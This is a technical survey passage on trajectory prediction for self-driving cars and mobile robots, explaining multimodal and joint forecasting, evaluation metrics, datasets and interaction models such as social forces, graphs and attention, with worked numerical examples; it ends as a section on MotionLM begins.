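# Safe and socially aware trajectory prediction for vehicles and robots that share space with others

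## The prediction task and the terms used to describe it

Trajectory prediction is the task of forecasting where nearby people and vehicles will go over the next few seconds, given where they have just been and what the surroundings look like. Self-driving cars need these forecasts to merge, turn and cross intersections, and mobile robots need them to move along pavements and through stations and corridors. A *trajectory* is a sequence of positions over time. The *ego agent* is the car or robot that has to choose its own trajectory, and the people and other vehicles in the scene are the other agents.

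Much of the difficulty comes from what the ego agent cannot observe. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) points out that an automated car cannot access other road users' intentions, goals or planned manoeuvres, and has to infer them from motion, context and traffic rules. The ego agent is also part of the traffic, so its own movement changes the trajectories it has to predict.

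### A merge, a human driver and a pedestrian

A self-driving car is in a slip lane, four seconds from the point where it merges onto a city street. On the street, a human driver is 32 metres from the same point and travelling at 8 metres per second (about 29 km/h), so the two cars will arrive together if neither changes speed. A pedestrian is standing at the kerb beside a crosswalk on the street, ten metres before the merge point. The human driver may brake, which lets the self-driving car in and probably lets the pedestrian cross, or may accelerate and go first.

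*Social Interactions for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adopts a definition under which road users interact when the possibility that they will want the same space at the same time influences what they do. Two drivers on different arms of a junction with traffic lights usually do not interact in this sense, because one has green and the other waits. At the merge, traffic law only partly determines what drivers do. A give-way sign may oblige the ego car to wait, but a courteous driver on the main road will often make room anyway, and Wang and colleagues use this courtesy as an example of social interaction.

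### What goes in and what comes out

A tracking system supplies each agent's recent positions, headings and speeds, typically ten times a second. A detailed map adds lane centres, lane boundaries, stop signs and crosswalks, and another input gives the state of the traffic lights. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) calls these inputs together the scene context, $C = (X, M, G)$, where $X$ holds the agents' past states, $M$ the road layout, and $G$ the traffic guidance such as lights and speed limits.

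Some of these inputs reduce prediction error much more than others. In *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving*, Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained a simple recurrent network with different inputs and measured its average error for vehicles over eight seconds, counting only the best of six forecasts. The error was 2.63 metres with motion history alone, 1.54 metres with the road map added, and 1.34 metres with traffic lights and a model of the interactions between agents added as well. Adding only the traffic lights to the map barely reduced the error, to 1.52 metres, perhaps because a car's braking already indicates the colour of its light.

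The ego agent's route is a different kind of input, because the ego agent knows its own destination but is not given those of the other agents. Caesar, Kabzan and colleagues (2021) note in *nuPlan* that without a known destination, a left turn and a right turn at an intersection can be equally likely.

The output is therefore a short list of possible trajectories with probabilities that sum to one. Each distinct possible future is called a *mode*. In the merge, the human driver has at least two modes, yielding and going first. Many models also give each mode a spread, so the full forecast is a weighted mixture of bell-shaped distributions around a few paths.

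### Why the average of two futures can be useless

Suppose a model may output only one path for the human driver. If the driver yields by braking gently, the car will have travelled 20 metres after four seconds. If the driver goes first, it will have travelled 44 metres. A model that minimises the expected squared error does best by predicting the mean, and when both futures are equally likely the mean is

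$$0.5 \times 20 + 0.5 \times 44 = 32 \text{ metres}.$$

The averaged forecast puts the other car at the merge point just as the ego car arrives. It describes a driver who holds speed into a collision that both real options avoid.

Cui, Radosavljevic and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Trajectory Predictions for Autonomous Driving using Deep Convolutional Networks*, showed the same failure in space instead of time. For a vehicle that could go straight or turn right at an intersection, a single-output network predicted roughly the mean of the two paths. They instead trained a network to output several trajectories. Each training step corrected only the trajectory closest to the vehicle's actual path and pushed its probability towards one, so different outputs came to specialise in different manoeuvres. *Social GAN* (2018) describes the averaging problem for pedestrians in crowds. A person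 can pass an oncoming pedestrian on either side, but the average of those two paths leads to a collision.

### Marginal, joint and conditional prediction

With several agents there is a further choice about what to forecast. Write $Y_i$ for the future trajectory of agent $i$.

A *marginal prediction* forecasts the future of a single agent, $p(Y_i \mid C)$. It can use the other agents' past motion, but it does not specify which future of one agent goes with which future of another. A *joint prediction* covers the whole scene, $p(Y_1, \ldots, Y_N \mid C)$, and each of its modes contains one future for every agent, with those futures consistent with each other.

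Invented numbers for the human driver and the pedestrian make the difference concrete:

| | Pedestrian crosses | Pedestrian waits |
|---|---|---|
| Driver yields | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Driver goes first | 0.01 | 0.39 |

Adding the rows and columns of this joint table gives the marginal forecasts, a probability of 0.60 that the driver yields and 0.56 that the pedestrian crosses. Both are correct, but a planner that has only these two figures and treats them as independent will assign a probability of 0.40 × 0.56, or about 22 percent, to the driver accelerating while the pedestrian steps out. The true figure is 1 percent. Konstantinidis, Dallari Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, warn that such inconsistent forecasts can make an automated car brake needlessly hard, drive very conservatively or, worse, carry out an unsafe plan. For pedestrian crowds, *Recent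 Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025) describes the choice between marginal and joint forecasts as a trade-off, since marginal forecasts scale better but cannot rule out contradictory, overlapping paths. The computation needed for consistency grows quickly with the number of agents, since ten agents with six modes each already allow about 60 million combinations.

A *conditional prediction* forecasts what the other agents will do given an observed future of the ego agent, $p(Y_{\text{others}} \mid Y_{\text{ego}} = y, C)$. For example, observing the ego car pull ahead should raise the probability that the human driver yields. An *interventional prediction* forecasts what happens if the ego agent is made to follow a plan that the others do not know in advance, and it can differ from the conditional prediction based on the same data.

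Conditioning can also be used to measure how strongly two agents affect each other. If learning one agent's future changes the forecast for another, the two are probably interacting. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (Tolstaya, Mahjourian and colleagues, 2021) proposed an interactivity score based on this idea. Ettinger and colleagues applied this score using the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The divergence exceeded 10 for 73 percent of agent pairs in scenes they had picked for interaction, compared with 48 percent in their ordinary validation scenes.

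### How researchers score a forecast

The usual measures compare forecasts with what the agents went on to do. *Trajectory Prediction Meets Large Language Models* (2025) gives the common definition of the average displacement error, ADE, for the $k$-th forecast $\hat{y}^{k}$ of a real trajectory $y$ with $T$ time steps:

$$\text{ADE}^{k} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \hat{y}^{k}_t - y_t \rVert.$$

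The final displacement error, FDE, is the distance at the last step only. When a model outputs $K$ forecasts, *minADE* and *minFDE* are the errors of the best one. Suppose a model gives two forecasts for the human driver, in metres travelled along the lane, and the driver then brakes harder than expected:

| Seconds ahead | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast: yields | 7 | 13 | 17 | 20 |
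| Forecast: goes first | 9 | 19 | 31 | 44 |
| What the driver did | 7 | 12 | 15 | 16 |

The yielding forecast is off by 0, 1, 2 and 4 metres, so its ADE is 7/4 = 1.75 metres and its FDE is 4 metres. The other forecast is off by 2, 7, 16 and 28 metres, so its ADE is 13.25 metres and its FDE is 28 metres. The minADE is therefore 1.75 metres and the minFDE is 4 metres. For joint predictions, these metrics average the errors of all agents within each predicted scene, then take the minimum over scenes. The score therefore cannot combine an accurate forecast for the driver from one scene with an accurate forecast for the pedestrian from another.

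The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which no forecast comes close enough. Wilson, Qi and colleagues (2023), in *Argoverse 2*, set the limit at 2 metres from the true end point, so the example above counts as a miss. Ettinger and colleagues use limits that grow with time and speed and are stricter across the lane than along it. For a fast car eight seconds ahead, they allow 3 metres across and 6 along, because they treat predicting the wrong lane as a different mistake from predicting the wrong speed.

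None of these measures depends on the probabilities. In the example, the model could have assigned yielding a probability of 0.01 and still scored 1.75 metres. *Mean average precision*, or mAP, does take the probabilities into account. The evaluator ranks forecasts by confidence and marks each as a match or a miss. Each agent can have only one match, and further forecasts for it count as false alarms. The evaluator then gradually lowers the confidence threshold for accepting forecasts and plots precision (the share of accepted forecasts that match) against recall (the share of agents with a match). The area under this curve is the average precision. The evaluator averages this value over eight kinds of movement, such as going straight, turning left and making a U-turn, so that rare manoeuvres count as much as common ones. Ettinger and colleagues found that minADE kept improving as a model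 made more guesses, whereas mAP peaked at three guesses for forecasts of three or five seconds and at six guesses for forecasts of eight seconds.

The best-of-$K$ rule can make a model look much more accurate than scoring a single forecast does. Wilson and colleagues report that the winner of the 2022 Argoverse 2 challenge had a final error of 1.36 metres on the best of its six forecasts, but 4.61 metres when it was limited to one. On the road, there is no way to tell in advance which of the six will turn out best, and the Stanford AI Lab raises this objection to best-of-$N$ scoring in general. Bouzidi and colleagues also found that a smaller error does not always produce better driving.

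### From perception to control

In the usual design, prediction is the second of four stages. Perception turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of tracked objects on a map. Prediction adds their possible futures. The *planner* then chooses the ego agent's trajectory, commonly by minimising a function that penalises slow progress, harsh motion and deviation from the route, subject to constraints that keep the car clear of the predicted paths. Control converts the chosen trajectory into steering, throttle and braking. In the merge, perception detects a car 32 metres away and a person at the kerb, prediction gives two possible futures for the car, yielding or going first, the planner chooses whether to slow down, and control applies the brakes if needed.

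Yao (2026), in *Long-term Traffic Scene Prediction via Polynomial Representations in Autonomous Driving*, calls the one-way flow from prediction to planning a simplification, because the car's planned trajectory affects what other road users are likely to do. A strictly one-way flow is also known to make the car overly cautious. Some newer systems train a single network to turn sensor data into a planned trajectory, but Yao observes that the competitive ones typically keep motion prediction as an explicit intermediate task.

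### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

An *open-loop test* compares outputs with recorded data, and the outputs never affect what happens next. All the accuracy measures above are open-loop. In a *closed-loop test*, the ego agent's actions change the situations it meets next, so small errors can accumulate.

Closed-loop simulation needs a way to determine how the other road users move. The simplest is to replay their recorded motion, but then they can't respond to the ego car. If the ego car let a human driver go first in the recording, and a new planner pulls in ahead instead, the replayed driver still accelerates and hits the ego car. Caesar and colleagues cite earlier work in which such artefacts caused the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation. The alternative is a *reactive agent*, a simulated road user that responds to the ego agent.

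Even then, some road users may not respond to the ego car. *Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator in which reactive cars follow their lane centre and adjust their speed with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard car-following formula. Pedestrians and cyclists still repeat their logged movements because their behaviour is harder to model. In this simulator, the driver in the merge would brake for the ego car, but the pedestrian would walk on as recorded.

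### Roads and pedestrian space

Cars have a narrower range of plausible futures than pedestrians because they are heavy, cannot move sideways, and mostly keep to lanes and rules (Mozaffari, Al-Jarrah and colleagues, 2019, *Deep Learning-based Vehicle Behaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Applications*). People on foot can stop or turn within a step, and in places such as a station concourse they have no lanes to follow. Mozaffari and colleagues add that vehicles present their own difficulties, because a single give-way sign can completely change how drivers approach a junction.

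The significance of a prediction error depends on how fast agents move and how close together they are. When Ettinger and colleagues assumed that every agent would keep its current velocity for eight seconds, the average error was 11.0 metres for vehicles and 1.55 metres for pedestrians. Relative to the distance travelled, these errors are similar, since a pedestrian covers perhaps 11 metres in that time and a car at 50 km/h about 111, so the smaller figure does not mean that pedestrians are easier to predict. Pedestrians also routinely pass within arm's reach of one another. An error of 1.5 metres along the lane seldom matters to a car on an open road, but an error of that size in a corridor can lead to a collision.

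### The main datasets

Five collections of recorded motion recur in this field:

- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset holds 574 hours of driving from six US cities, which Ettinger and colleagues searched for merges, turns and other interactions; in the version of the task that *MotionLM* (2023) describes, a model sees one second and must output six weighted trajectories for the next eight.
- Argoverse 2 contains 250,000 scenarios of eleven seconds from six US cities, five seconds to observe and six to forecast, which Wilson and colleagues selected for unusual or difficult motion.
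- nuScenes, by Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019), in *nuScenes*, offers 1,000 twenty-second scenes from Boston and Singapore with full camera, lidar and radar data, and includes idealised routes for the ego car.
- nuPlan combines 1,282 hours of manual driving in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore with a closed-loop simulator, and so tests planners as well as predictors.
- ETH and UCY are older and far smaller recordings of pedestrians, still useful because they contain thousands of encounters between people on foot.

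## How models represent the influence of people and vehicles on one another

To predict the human driver's path in the merge, a model needs to account for how the ego car and the pedestrian affect it. Researchers first modeled this influence with hand-written equations for forces between people, and later trained neural networks to learn it from recordings. Several tests since 2019 suggest that the networks often learned less of it than their designers assumed.

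### Social forces

Helbing and Molnár, in *Social force model for pedestrian dynamics* (1995), described a pedestrian as if forces were pushing and pulling on them. The forces are not physical. Each one stands for a motivation to speed up, slow down or turn, and the total for pedestrian $\alpha$ is a sum:

$$\vec{F}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\tau}\left(v^0\vec{e}_\alpha - \vec{v}_\alpha\right) + \sum_\beta \vec{F}_{\alpha\beta} + \sum_B \vec{F}_{\alpha B} + \sum_i \vec{F}_{\alpha i}.$$

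The first term returns the walker to a desired speed $v^0$ in a desired direction $\vec{e}_\alpha$, with a relaxation time $\tau$ of half a second. The next two terms repel the walker from other pedestrians and from walls. The last term attracts the walker to friends, street artists or window displays, and this attraction usually fades as the walker loses interest. Anything outside the walker's field of view has half the effect.

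The repulsion from another pedestrian $\beta$ depends on where $\beta$ is about to step. Let $\vec{r}$ be the vector from $\beta$ to $\alpha$, and $s$ the distance that $\beta$ covers in two seconds. The model draws an ellipse along $\beta$'s path, with a half-width $b$ given by

$$2b = \sqrt{\left(\lVert\vec{r}\rVert + \lVert\vec{r} - s\,\vec{e}_\beta\rVert\right)^2 - s^2},$$

and the force pushes $\alpha$ down the slope of the potential $V = 2.1\,e^{-b/0.3}$, with $b$ in metres.

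For example, two people walk towards each other at 1.34 metres per second, the mean speed in the original simulations. They are 1.34 metres apart along the corridor, and each is 0.3 metres to the left of the other's line of travel. Then $s$ is 2.68 metres, both distances in the formula are 1.373 metres, and $b$ is 0.3 metres. The force on each person is $(2.1/0.3)\,e^{-1} \approx 2.6$ metres per second squared, directly to that person's right. After a step of 0.1 seconds, each has a sideways speed of 0.26 metres per second. The first term pulls them back towards a straight course at about 0.5 metres per second squared, but the repulsion is still around 2, so they keep moving apart.

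In larger simulations, opposing streams of walkers formed lanes, and two groups took turns passing through a narrow door, although the model had no rule for either behavior. Helbing and Molnár left attraction out of those simulations, so the results support only the repulsive part of the model. Variants of the social force model remain in use, including a predictive one in pedestrian safety work from 2026.

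### Pooling what neighbours have been doing

A hand-written force has the same shape for every pair of strangers. Alahi, Goel and colleagues (2016), in *Social LSTM*, tried to learn the interaction from data instead. An LSTM is a recurrent network that reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it, a vector called the hidden state. *Social LSTM* runs one copy for each pedestrian. At every step it lays a grid over the surroundings of person $i$ and adds up the hidden states of the neighbours in each cell:

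$$H^i_t(m,n,:) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \mathbf{1}_{mn}\!\left[x^j_t - x^i_t,\; y^j_t - y^i_t\right] h^j_{t-1}.$$

Here $h^j_{t-1}$ is neighbour $j$'s hidden state, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}_{mn}$ equals one if that neighbour stands in cell $(m,n)$. To predict the next step, the network takes the pooled grid and the person's own position as inputs. During forecasting, predicted positions replace observed ones, so each person's forecast affects other people's forecasts.

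Pooling handles any number of neighbours but loses some detail. It represents people in the same grid cell by a single sum and leaves out anyone outside the grid.

On five ETH and UCY scenes, the average error fell from 0.44 for separate LSTMs to 0.27 with pooling. A simpler version that pooled only the neighbours' positions, with no hidden states, scored 0.28, so most of the measured gain came from including those positions. The hidden states helped most in the crowded UCY scene, where the error was 0.27 with them and 0.35 without, but they slightly increased the error in the two ETH scenes. At the end of the forecast, the network's error was 0.61, about the same as the 0.60 of a social force model extended with group ties and predicted destinations.

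### Graphs with typed edges

A grid represents a bus and a child the same way if they occupy the same cell. *Trajectron++* (Salzmann, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2020) replaces the grid with a graph in which each agent is a node with a class, such as car, bus or pedestrian, and directed edges represent influence. An edge runs from agent $i$ to agent $j$ if $i$ is within the perception range assigned to $j$'s class. Drivers look further ahead than people on foot, so a pedestrian can influence a car without the car influencing the pedestrian.

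In the merge, the human driver is 22 metres from the pedestrian. If the ranges were, for illustration, 30 metres for drivers and 10 for pedestrians, the graph would have an edge from the pedestrian to the driver but not from the driver to the pedestrian, even though the pedestrian at the kerb is watching that car. Salzmann and colleagues describe distance as a proxy for influence, and how well it works depends heavily on the ranges chosen.

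The encoder then works in stages:

- It adds up the states of all neighbours of the same class, which preserves how many there are.
- It passes each sum through a small LSTM whose weights belong to that type of edge, so pedestrian-to-bus influence has different weights from car-to-car influence.
- It combines the edge types into one influence vector, with learned weights for how much each type matters at that moment.
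- It joins this vector to a summary of the agent's own history.

The decoder predicts control actions, such as acceleration and steering rate for a vehicle, and computes positions from them, so it cannot forecast a car sliding sideways.

Distance also doesn't capture how two vehicles are related on the road. A car five metres behind calls for a different reaction than a car five metres away in the next lane. *SocialFormer* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) classifies edges by road relation: longitudinal for one vehicle ahead of another, lateral for adjacent lanes, intersecting for crossing lanes, and a separate type for pedestrians. Each edge carries the straight-line distance and the probability of the relation, and edges between vehicles also carry the distance along the lane. Under this scheme, the two cars in the merge have an intersecting relation long before they are close.

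### Attention

Summing gives every neighbour in a group the same say. Attention replaces the plain sum with a weighted one and computes the weights afresh for each agent and each moment. From every agent's representation the network derives three vectors: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. Agent $i$'s weight on agent $j$, and its updated representation, are

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_l \exp(q_i \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad \tilde{h}_i = \sum_j a_{ij} v_j,$$

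where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights for each agent sum to one.

Suppose the human driver's query gives scaled scores of 2 with the ego car's key, 1 with the driver's own and 0 with the pedestrian's. The weights are then 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so two thirds of the driver's new representation comes from the ego car. If the pedestrian steps off the kerb, the pedestrian's key changes, and a new score of 3 would raise the pedestrian's weight to 0.67 and reduce the ego car's to 0.24. The pedestrian has a separate query, so the pedestrian's weight on the driver can differ from the driver's weight on the pedestrian.

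Most recent forecasting networks use some form of attention, including MotionLM, which predicts several agents' futures together. Full attention compares every agent with every other, so the computation grows with the square of the number of agents.

### Adding maps and inferred goals

Much of a person's path depends on where they are going and what is in their way. *Trajectron++* crops a local map around each agent, rotates it to match the agent's heading, and uses an image network to convert it into a vector, which is combined with the model's other vectors. *SocialFormer* represents the map as a second graph, in which lane segments connect to the segments ahead and to neighbouring lanes that a driver may legally enter.

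Destinations are harder because the model has to infer them. *VISTA* (Da Silva Martins, Aldea and Le Hégarat-Mascle, 2025) does this in a separate first stage. An image network labels the scene by surface type. A second network combines these labels with a pedestrian's past path to produce a heatmap of likely end points, from which the model takes several candidate goals. The second stage builds the trajectory one step at a time. At each step, it combines the goal with the path so far, uses attention to share information between all agents, and predicts each agent's next displacement. The updated positions become the input for the next step, and the process runs for twelve steps covering 4.8 seconds.

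Da Silva Martins and colleagues tested *VISTA* on MADRAS, a set of more than 7,000 pedestrian paths from the 2022 Festival of Lights in Lyon, where crowds reached four people per square metre. Y-Net, which *VISTA* is based on, forecasts each person's path separately, while MART forecasts everyone's paths jointly. Each model produced 20 forecasts per person.

| Model | Average error over all 20 forecasts (m) | minADE (m) | Collision rate |
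|---|---|---|---|
| Y-Net | 8.74 | 0.50 | 5.36% |
| MART | 0.69 | 0.17 | 2.14% |
| *VISTA* | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.03% |

Of the two joint models, MART has a minADE one centimetre better than *VISTA*'s, but its predictions contain more collisions, which minADE does not measure. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, which consists of overhead recordings of a university campus, MART again has the slightly better minADE (7.60 pixels against 7.85), but it has a collision rate of 1.50 percent, while *VISTA* has no collisions.

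The collision rate is the share of all pairs of people, across all time steps, whose predicted positions are closer than a threshold. Fifty people make 1,225 pairs, or 14,700 pair-steps over a 12-step forecast, so a rate of 2.14 percent means about 315 overlaps and 0.03 percent means about 4. The threshold is the largest distance that produces no collisions in the real recordings. This prevents false alarms in dense crowds, but it bases the limit on the closest pass in each dataset instead of on body width, so a forecast can have people brushing shoulders without counting a collision.

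### Do the models use their neighbours at all?

Attention weights show which information a network combined, but not whether including a neighbour improved the forecast. Researchers have tested whether it does in two ways.

Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues (2019), in *What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction*, compared learned models with a simple forecast that repeats a pedestrian's last observed displacement twelve times. This forecast has no parameters to train and uses no information about other people. Its average error over the five ETH and UCY scenes was 0.39 metres, compared with 0.44 and 0.45 for two leading networks. For comparison with models that draw 20 samples and keep the best, they added random variation to the direction. The average error of this version was 0.28 metres, compared with 0.32 for *Social GAN*.

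*Social GAN* was more accurate than the constant-velocity model in three of the five scenes, and had a higher average error mainly because of one, Hotel. Most people in Hotel walk up and down the image, while in the other four scenes most walk across it, so a network trained on those four was biased towards the wrong direction. When Schöller and colleagues gave a basic network relative motion as input and randomly rotated its training data, its error on Hotel fell from 1.59 to 0.30 metres. The constant-velocity model therefore won partly because the networks had memorised how people move in particular places. The same effect may have inflated the benefit of pooling in *Social LSTM*, which also took absolute coordinates as input.

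They then tested the effect of social information directly. With the rotation fix, the basic network had an average error of 0.42 metres without neighbours and 0.47 when it was also given the past paths of the twelve nearest people. Even with those people's true future paths, which no real system could have, its error was 0.44. One of these forecasts went straight into a standing group whose positions the network had been given. However, the network received the neighbours as a plain list of coordinates, and a better encoder might have made use of them.

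In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) used Shapley values to examine networks with elaborate encoders, including *Trajectron++*. Shapley values are a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors. An input's contribution is the drop in error when it is added, averaged over all combinations of the other inputs. For example, a model's error might be 3.0 with a motionless, isolated target, 0.50 with the target's real past, 2.90 with one neighbour only, and 0.45 with both. Adding the neighbour reduces the error by 0.10 without the past and by 0.05 with it, so the neighbour's contribution is the average, 0.075. The past's contribution, calculated the same way, is 2.475.

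Makansi and colleagues measured how much the most influential neighbour in each scene contributed to the prediction. As a control, they inserted a random person from another time or place. On ETH-UCY, the Stanford Drone Dataset and nuScenes, the real neighbours contributed almost nothing, about as much as the random person did. Removing all neighbours from the input to *Trajectron++* raised its minADE from 0.30 to 0.31 on ETH-UCY and left it at 0.49 on nuScenes.

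By contrast, on tracking data from NBA games, removing the other players and the ball raised the error of *Trajectron++* by 36 percent, and that of a variant with a separate edge for each neighbour by 57 percent. The architectures can therefore learn interaction when the data contain enough of it. In the usual benchmarks, most people walk undisturbed most of the time, and the past path of someone who has begun to swerve already shows the swerve. *Trajectron++* may have had little to gain from its edges on these benchmarks, or it may have missed the few cases that mattered. Makansi and colleagues caution that a low score does not show which explanation is correct.

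### Evidence from newer models

No one appears to have published a direct repeat of either study on current models. The existing evidence consists of ablations, which compare a network with and without its social part, and a few new comparisons with constant-velocity predictions.

Some papers report a clear gain in accuracy from modeling social interaction. *Three-Step Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (2026) reports an average error of 1.35 for a network given one pedestrian's path and 1.02 for a network given everyone's. However, the data come from JTA, a collection of video-game scenes, so the pedestrians follow programmed rules. In *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a learned social predictor was more accurate than constant velocity in eight of ten robot tests. In the tenth test, its error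 was nearly double, which the paper attributes to overcompensation in a dense crowd.

In other settings, modelling social context helps little or makes predictions worse. *Multi-Person Human Motion Forecasting in Complex Scenes* (2026) found that social context reduced the path error of short-term forecasts by 3.4 millimetres for people moving around kitchens. *Trustworthy Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction via Pattern-Aware Interaction Modeling* (2025) reports good results in the busy ETH passageway but suggests that its interaction module may overfit on Hotel, where ordinary attention is enough. To address this problem, *Social-Mamba* (2026) uses a learned gate that can reduce the influence of social context for someone walking alone and increase it in a crowd.

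The ablation of *VISTA* may explain why the results look mixed. On the Stanford Drone Dataset, adding social attention lowered minADE by only 5 percent, from 8.55 to 8.12 pixels, but halved the collision rate from 4.28 to 2.10 percent. *TIGFlow-GRPO* (2026) likewise reports more low-quality outliers among the sampled forecasts without its interaction module. Average error mostly reflects people who are not interacting, so it can change very little even when hundreds of impossible overlaps disappear. However, *VISTA*'s collision rate fell the rest of the way to zero after its designers added encodings of the time step, which carry no information about neighbours. Some of the gain from adding an interaction module may also come from the larger network's extra capacity. Inserting random neighbours, as Makansi and colleagues did, would help to separate the effect of capacity from that of information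 about neighbours.

### Correlation and the reasons for giving way

A network can use a neighbour's motion to improve its forecasts without having learned who influences whom. Suppose that in many recordings of a crosswalk, drivers slow down while pedestrians start to walk. The pedestrians may have caused the braking, or the drivers may have braked for merging cars and the pedestrians took the opportunity to cross. Both may also have reacted to a signal further up the road that the tracker did not record. All three explanations produce the same correlation and similar forecasts in ordinary traffic, but they imply different driver behaviour if the pedestrian is absent.

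In *Sim-to-Real Causal Transfer*, Rahimi, Luan and colleagues (2023) define a neighbour's causal effect as the average distance between a person's path in the full scene and their path in the same scene with the neighbour removed. A real street scene can't be rerun with one person missing, so for an earlier benchmark, CausalAgents, human labellers marked which agents directly influenced a self-driving car. Rahimi and colleagues object that labellers miss indirect effects. For example, an elderly pedestrian may cause a second person to step aside, and that person then slows down a third, who never reacted to the first.

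Rahimi and colleagues built scenes of up to 18 people in the ORCA crowd simulator, which makes it easy to remove someone and run the scene again. Recent models were already fairly robust to the removal of an irrelevant person, more so than CausalAgents had suggested, but they still struggled with influence that passed through an intermediary. The researchers then trained a network so that removing a neighbour changed its internal representation more when the neighbour's true effect was larger. Combined with real ETH-UCY data, this training beat the unmodified network with only a quarter of the real recordings. However, the causal labels describe simulated people who follow ORCA's avoidance rules, and real people also give way for other reasons.

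Drivers may brake because the law requires it, out of courtesy or to protect themselves. A driver who brakes for a give-way sign will probably do so whatever the merging car does, while one who brakes out of courtesy may change their mind if the merging car hesitates. The two drivers' tracks in a dataset can be identical, so a model trained on tracks alone has little basis for telling them apart.

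## Predicting several agents' futures together

Two cars, A and B, approach a merge from different lanes and will reach it at the same moment. Neither has an advantage in speed or position, so a good separate forecast for each car gives a probability of one half to going first and one half to yielding. The ego car is behind them and needs a forecast of both. If its planner multiplies the separate forecasts, all four combinations come out equally likely:

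| Outcome | Separate forecasts multiplied | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes, B yields | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| B goes, A yields | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Both go | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| Both yield | 0.25 | 0.02 |

The joint figures are invented, but they reflect how rarely both drivers go. Each car goes with probability 0.50 in both columns. As with the driver and the pedestrian earlier, the separate forecasts are correct, and the error comes from multiplying them. A planner using the first column would brake for a one-in-four chance of a crash at every merge like this.

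Real forecasts show a milder version of the same error. The Waymo paper *MotionLM* compares two versions of its model, one that lets the forecasts for two agents influence each other and one that does not. Predicted agents overlapped at a rate of 0.029 with this influence and 0.040 without it. In one scene, a turning car hit a crossing cyclist in the separate forecasts but yielded in the joint forecast.

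### Avoiding a list of every combination

If each of $N$ agents has $K$ modes, there are $K^N$ possible scenes. This number is especially large for predictors that start from many template paths, or anchors. With 64 anchors per agent, two agents already have 4,096 joint anchors (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2025, *Parallel ModeSeq*). Most of these scenes are impossible or very unlikely, and a planner can use only a few of them.

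A *scene-level mixture* predicts those few directly. Scene Transformer, from 2021, is an early example. The general form is

$$p(Y_1,\ldots,Y_N \mid C) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(Y_i \mid k, C),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the probability of scene $k$. Within one scene, the agents vary independently around their predicted paths, and the dependence between them comes from sharing the same $k$. Ten agents and six scenes need only 60 trajectories. *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026) uses this approach in a driving network. Each scene has a learned vector that all agents share, and the network combines it with information about each agent to predict that scene's trajectories and probability.

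The drawback is that a few scenes have to cover every likely combination of outcomes. If three pairs of cars are interacting independently at different corners of an intersection, and each pair has two likely outcomes, there are eight likely scenes. A model that predicts only six scenes must leave out at least two of them, even though separate forecasts would need only two outcomes for each pair.

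*Pairwise scoring* keeps the separate forecasts and corrects their combinations. JFP, which Luo and colleagues published in 2022, first generates a small set of trajectories for each agent. It then learns a compatibility score $\psi_{ij}$ for each pair of trajectories belonging to different agents. In general form, the probability that agent 1 follows its trajectory $k_1$, agent 2 its trajectory $k_2$ and so on is

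$$p(k_1,\ldots,k_N) \propto \prod_i p_i(k_i) \prod_{i<j} \psi_{ij}(k_i,k_j).$$

Suppose the score is 1 when one car goes and the other yields, and 0.04 when both do the same. The four products for A and B are then 0.25, 0.25, 0.01 and 0.01. Dividing each by their sum, 0.52, gives the joint column of the table. Ten agents with six trajectories each form 45 pairs, which need 1,620 scores in total. The belief propagation algorithm combines these scores without listing all 60 million possible scenes. However, scoring can only choose among existing trajectories, so it can't add the gentle braking that A's merge would cause if no forecast for B includes it.

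M2I, also from 2022, labels one agent as the *influencer* and the other as the *reactor*. It forecasts the influencer alone, then forecasts the reactor given each of the influencer's futures:

$$p(Y_I, Y_R \mid C) = p(Y_I \mid C)\; p(Y_R \mid Y_I, C).$$

With A as the influencer, the probability that A goes and B yields is 0.50 × 0.96 = 0.48. This approach works well when the roles are clear, such as when one car follows another. But M2I takes its training labels from a hand-written rule, and at an even merge each driver influences the other.

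*Diffusion* generates whole scenes from random noise. Stack the future positions of all agents into one long vector $x_0$. Training adds noise of varying strength,

$$x_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is random and $\alpha_s$ falls from nearly one to nearly zero as the noise level $s$ rises. A network learns to estimate the noise from $x_s$ and the scene context. To make a forecast, the sampler starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The network processes all the agents' noisy paths together, so if A's path starts to turn into a merge, the next correction can slow B.

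MotionDiffuser applies this method to driving scenes. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) write in *Mode-as-Sequence* that diffusion predictors cover possible futures better and give more control over the output, but are less suitable for real-time use because they denoise repeatedly. The denoising steps must run one after another, so 50 steps of 5 milliseconds each, for example, would take a quarter of a second.

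### MotionLM: forecasting in half-second steps

*MotionLM* generates a scene the way a language model generates a sentence, one token at a time from a fixed vocabulary. Each *motion token* describes how an agent moves over half a second.

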